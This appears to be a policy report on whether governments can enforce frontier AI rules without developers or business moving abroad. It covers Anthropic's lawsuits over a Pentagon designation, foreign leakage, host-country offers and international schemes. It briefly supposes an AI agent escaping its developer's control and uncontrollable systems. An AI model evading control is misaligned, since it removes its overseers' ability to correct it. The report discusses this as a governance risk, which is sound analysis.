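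The announcement went further than the law allowed, and the government later retreated from it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed.

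| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The Californian judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had no sound basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model. The appeals court found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In April, it had refused to suspend the designation after weighing financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation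 Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

Morse expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request for rehearing was still pending on 20 November.

These cases suggest that a developer fighting an order not to leave would face a long wait and an uncertain result. Anthropic waited more than five months for its first final judgment, and then lost in the other court. A judge might be more willing to help if officials had openly said they were punishing the developer for its opinions.

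The dispute also shows how a government can make leaving more attractive. Amazon and Google do business with the military, and they supply Anthropic with computing power and sell its models. If Hegseth had enforced his original ban, Anthropic would have lost those partners even if it stayed in the United States. Under the model of exit costs, a company has less to lose by leaving when it has already lost much of what it would leave behind.

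Anthropic nevertheless stayed, and the designation did not stop its growth. Woodruff cites the dispute as an example of government conduct that might make developers want to leave. Stopping them from leaving would also remove one restraint on officials, and established developers would then have to rely on the courts and Congress for protection. Foreign researchers and founders with no company yet can instead start in another country, before the US government has any weights or chips to control.

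## Foreign rivals, competing host countries and agreements between states

Enforcement can shift business to foreign developers even if no domestic developer moves abroad. If a government halts a model in San Francisco, a company in Beijing may win its customers. Officials and companies often cite this kind of leakage as a reason not to enforce AI rules strictly.

### How activity leaks when nobody moves

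Customers can switch fastest. A software company that loses access to an American model can start using a Chinese open-weight model within days. It can run that model on American chips through an American cloud provider, so China's chip shortage doesn't prevent the switch. Investors can put new money into a developer with fewer obligations, and researchers can take their next job there. In research on carbon permits, Chen and colleagues found that investment shifted away from regulated areas but that trade didn't change significantly, which suggests that investment is the most important of these to watch.

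Leakage to foreign rivals depends on what the rule covers. The EU's rules on selling general-purpose models apply to OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot alike, so enforcing them doesn't favour a foreign supplier, except where people download open weights and run them privately. But the US government could enforce an order to stop training against OpenAI and could not stop Moonshot from training in Beijing. Leakage is therefore a bigger problem for a government that halts development at home than for a regulator that controls access to a market.

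### The argument for easing off

At a Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects this and similar statements. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China.

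OpenAI and Google would gain from lighter rules, which is a reason to be sceptical of their argument. But people who want AI development to slow down make a similar argument, and theirs is harder to dismiss. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its pace, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed. Amodei also thought that democracies could slow down only so far, because of a perceived need to stay ahead of China. A laboratory that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier to rivals that continue, which would leave the world no safer. By the same reasoning, a regulator that halts a careful developer may leave the most dangerous work to developers it can't regulate.

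Abiri, a law professor in China, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country gives up safety oversight to win the race. He accepts for the sake of argument that the race matters, but argues that deregulation is a bad way to compete. In his view, the policy makes sense only if moving faster for a while produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers substantially, and racing ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

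He rejects all of these assumptions, arguing that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last and that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. In his view, unsafe models also endanger the country that builds them, first through cyberattacks and misinformation, then by helping people make biological weapons, and eventually through systems that nobody can control. If every country deregulates for fear of the others, all of them become less safe.

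### How large is the American lead?

Abiri's main evidence on the first assumption is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These figures come from Stanford's AI Index for 2025 and are now old. They are also based on people choosing the better of two chatbot answers, which may miss differences in harder work such as long programming tasks.

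In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American models. The gap may be larger, because OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger unreleased models. Still, American developers are not years ahead, even though the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. This supports Abiri's view that leads don't last, but it also helps his opponents' case, because a short lead is easy to lose.

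Whether a rule would cost American developers their lead depends on how it slows them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are six months ahead:

- A one-month review before each release would cut the lead to five months and keep it there, provided that developers could train their next model in the meantime.
- A rule that slowed all their work by 10% would cost about 1.2 months of lead a year, so the lead would last about five years.
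- A six-month halt to training would remove the lead at once.

This probably overstates the loss. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, for example by training on their answers, so slower American progress would probably slow them too. Even if it didn't, audits and incident reports would hardly affect the American lead. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against long halts than against the lower levels of the pyramid.

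A short lead also limits what a halt can achieve. Suppose the US government blocks a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally good one five months later. Software companies could use those five months to repair many of the flaws, but the government would need China's cooperation to gain much more time.

### Do safety rules slow developers down?

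Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. He cites Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued in 1995 that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that repay some or all of the cost of complying. He also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. In his view, environmental standards created Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry.

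These findings fit the other evidence that companies tolerate modest costs, but they don't show that safety rules would make AI developers faster. Emissions standards encouraged carmakers to build cleaner cars, as intended, and the equivalent in AI would be better safeguards. Anthropic, for example, trained a filter while American export controls kept Fable 5 off the market, although the public lost access to the model for 18 days.

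Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets looks weaker. The carbon studies found the opposite. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) reports that private AI investment is nearly ten times as large in the United States as in the EU, which has stricter rules. The gap doesn't show that the AI Act drove investors away, since American technology companies attracted far more capital than European ones long before the Act existed.

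There is little direct evidence about AI developers because the frontier laws are new and mostly require documents. Developers have kept releasing models since California's law took effect in January 2026, and their revenue has grown very quickly, so the existing rules probably don't delay them much. There is no such evidence yet for a rule that requires lengthy testing or an order to stop training.

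### What host countries offered in 2026

Besides foreign rivals, a strict regulator has to worry that foreign governments may invite its developers to move. The clearest invitation came from Austria, after the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two best models. In late June, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, proposing that the EU explore hosting Anthropic. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suits this company" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*).

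Pröll did not explain how a move would work and admitted that people would doubt it was possible, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). His letter was only one member state's proposal, and it specified no funding, site or supply of chips. Two weeks earlier, Virkkunen had responded to the American order by calling for cooperation and saying that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (APA's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026)). This suggests she mainly wanted Europeans to regain access to the models.

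The United States lifted its remaining controls two days after Reuters reported the letter, which removed the immediate reason to leave. Anthropic has stayed in San Francisco and is preparing to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO* reports that the company has appointed an investment platform to reach British investors. It can therefore raise money in Europe without moving there.

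Austria offered legal stability but did not promise lighter rules. A developer based in Vienna would be subject to the AI Act, and European regulators could reach its managers and offices. Toma notes the irony that critics had expected the Act to drive AI companies away. He doubts that stability is enough, because the company would still depend on American chips and cloud providers.

Singapore has been more successful, although it has attracted a different kind of investment. The Executive Brief's *Singapore courts OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic, but Washington and Beijing complicate “neutral...”* says the government presents the country as an "economic safe haven". Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that Singapore may be "boring" next to New York or Paris, but that it is stable, predictable and trusted. In January 2026 the government announced 1 billion Singapore dollars (about $780 million)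 for AI infrastructure and capabilities. It also plans to open Kampong AI, an industrial park with offices and housing for start-ups, in 2028.

OpenAI has had a regional office in Singapore since 2024. In 2026 it committed 300 million Singapore dollars ($234 million) to the local AI industry and announced an applied AI laboratory, its first outside the United States. The laboratory will be a base for engineers who adapt OpenAI's products for customers. Google DeepMind has also opened an applied laboratory in Singapore, and Anthropic has advertised jobs there in finance, product support and economic research. Companies that have expanded in Singapore mention its engineers and the many multinationals with regional head offices there, which suggests they came more for staff and customers than for lighter rules.

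These are small commitments for a frontier developer. OpenAI's $234 million is about two days of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and the government's $780 million would pay for about 2% of the New Carlisle data centre. If Singapore adopted a strict AI law, OpenAI might close its laboratory there but would lose little of its ability to train models.

Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London* that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking record amounts of office space in the city. The article appeared on 11 June, the day before the American order against Anthropic, so the order did not cause the expansion. Abu Dhabi obtained a huge data centre for OpenAI, a more substantial gain than offices, but with the US government's approval.

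None of these places has attracted a frontier developer's headquarters. Governments may compete more through their general laws than through special offers. The EU, for instance, has delayed its rules on high-risk AI. Abiri adds that the Trump administration has pressed allies to deregulate, so foreign governments may weaken their rules even if no developer threatens to leave.

### What governments could do together

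If several countries enforced similar rules, a developer would gain less by moving, and customers would gain less by switching to foreign rivals. The main proposals differ in how many participants they need.

| Proposal | Who must join | What a holdout gains | Has a government adopted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common safety limits | The United States and China, at least | Faster progress for its developers | No binding limits shared by both |
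| Certification of countries, with trade limits | Most large importers and chip suppliers | Developers and jobs, but at the cost of lost trade | No |
| Duties on cloud providers | Countries where the largest providers are based | Customers that other providers refuse | The United States proposed a limited version in 2024 |
| Conditions set by investors and insurers | Most of those a developer could turn to | Business that others refuse | Not for frontier AI risks |

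**Common limits.** Chinese and American officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. In September 2026 the two governments held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

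Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He also signed an accord with six American AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), so a company that dislikes it does not need to move abroad to avoid it.

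The talks with China continued anyway. On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he hoped to discuss a channel for warning of risks, and norms for testing models, at a summit in Shenzhen (凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026)). Such a channel could help both governments respond if an AI agent escaped its developer's control, but it would not stop Chinese developers from catching up while the US government halted an American one. Preventing that would require both countries to accept limits and be able to check each other's compliance. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. AI may be harder to inspect, because a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

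In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. The threat resembles the blacklisting of tax havens.

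In aviation, the United States already limits market access for companies whose home country oversees them poorly. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that Mexico's safety oversight fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the regulator found that Mexico met the standards again. The restriction gave the airlines a reason to press their own government for better oversight.

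An AI scheme would need many members before it put much pressure on a country that refused to join. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country would gain $3 billion a year by hosting developers under weak rules. If only a few small importers joined the scheme, the country might lose $1 billion a year in exports, so it would stay out. If most large economies joined, it might lose $10 billion a year and would do better to seek certification.

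The trade limits would be difficult to enforce. Customs officers can identify a Mexican aircraft, but they can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. The scheme would also be hard to apply to the United States or China, because few countries would stop trading with either over AI oversight. Governments that had agreed on a global minimum tax exempted American companies when the United States objected.

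**Cloud providers.** Most frontier developers rent their computing power, so governments could regulate them through the companies that supply it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers verify their customers' identities, keep records of large computing jobs, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks and airlines already check customers' identities and refuse some of them.

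A provider can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing the job has used. It would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer is using or whether they ran a required safety test. The proposal also covers companies that own data centres, because Google could otherwise avoid the checks by training on its own chips.

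This plan needs fewer governments than certification does, because five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. The United States could impose legal duties on them wherever their data centres are. In 2024 it proposed, under an executive order by President Biden, requiring American providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the requirement took effect. Heim and colleagues want many countries to take part, to prevent regulatory flight. A foreign provider outside the plan could serve customers that American companies had refused, but it would need a large supply of chips, which the United States could try to block.

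Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a laboratory start with a step it can take alone, publishing who inside the company has the power to stop a model, who approved each major decision, and how long the company spends checking its systems compared with building them. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop a model, and after that a law would make the arrangement binding. The researchers examined fifty older safeguards, such as referees and banking supervision, and found that almost all began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for the others.

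A laboratory that only publishes information gives up little to its rivals, because it doesn't have to slow down or reveal how its models work. But publication alone doesn't stop a model. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to employees'. The evaluators can warn and publish their findings, but Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories no outsider can stop a model.

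A bank lending $10 billion for a data centre could make each payment depend on an auditor's approval of the developer's safeguards. This condition would still apply if the developer moved abroad, because it would be part of the contract. But investors who want a quick return have little reason to insist on it. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argues that those who finance such deals are betting on rapid development. If a cautious bank refused to lend, a less cautious fund could lend instead.

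Insurers have the same problem unless a government makes insurance compulsory. An international treaty requires large oil tankers to carry proof of pollution insurance to enter a member country's ports, so a shipowner can't avoid the requirement by registering the ship elsewhere. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the EU don't require developers to insure against a catastrophe. A country with a large market could require this of every developer that wants to sell there, without waiting for a treaty. But insurers might find it hard to set a price because they have no record of past AI catastrophes.
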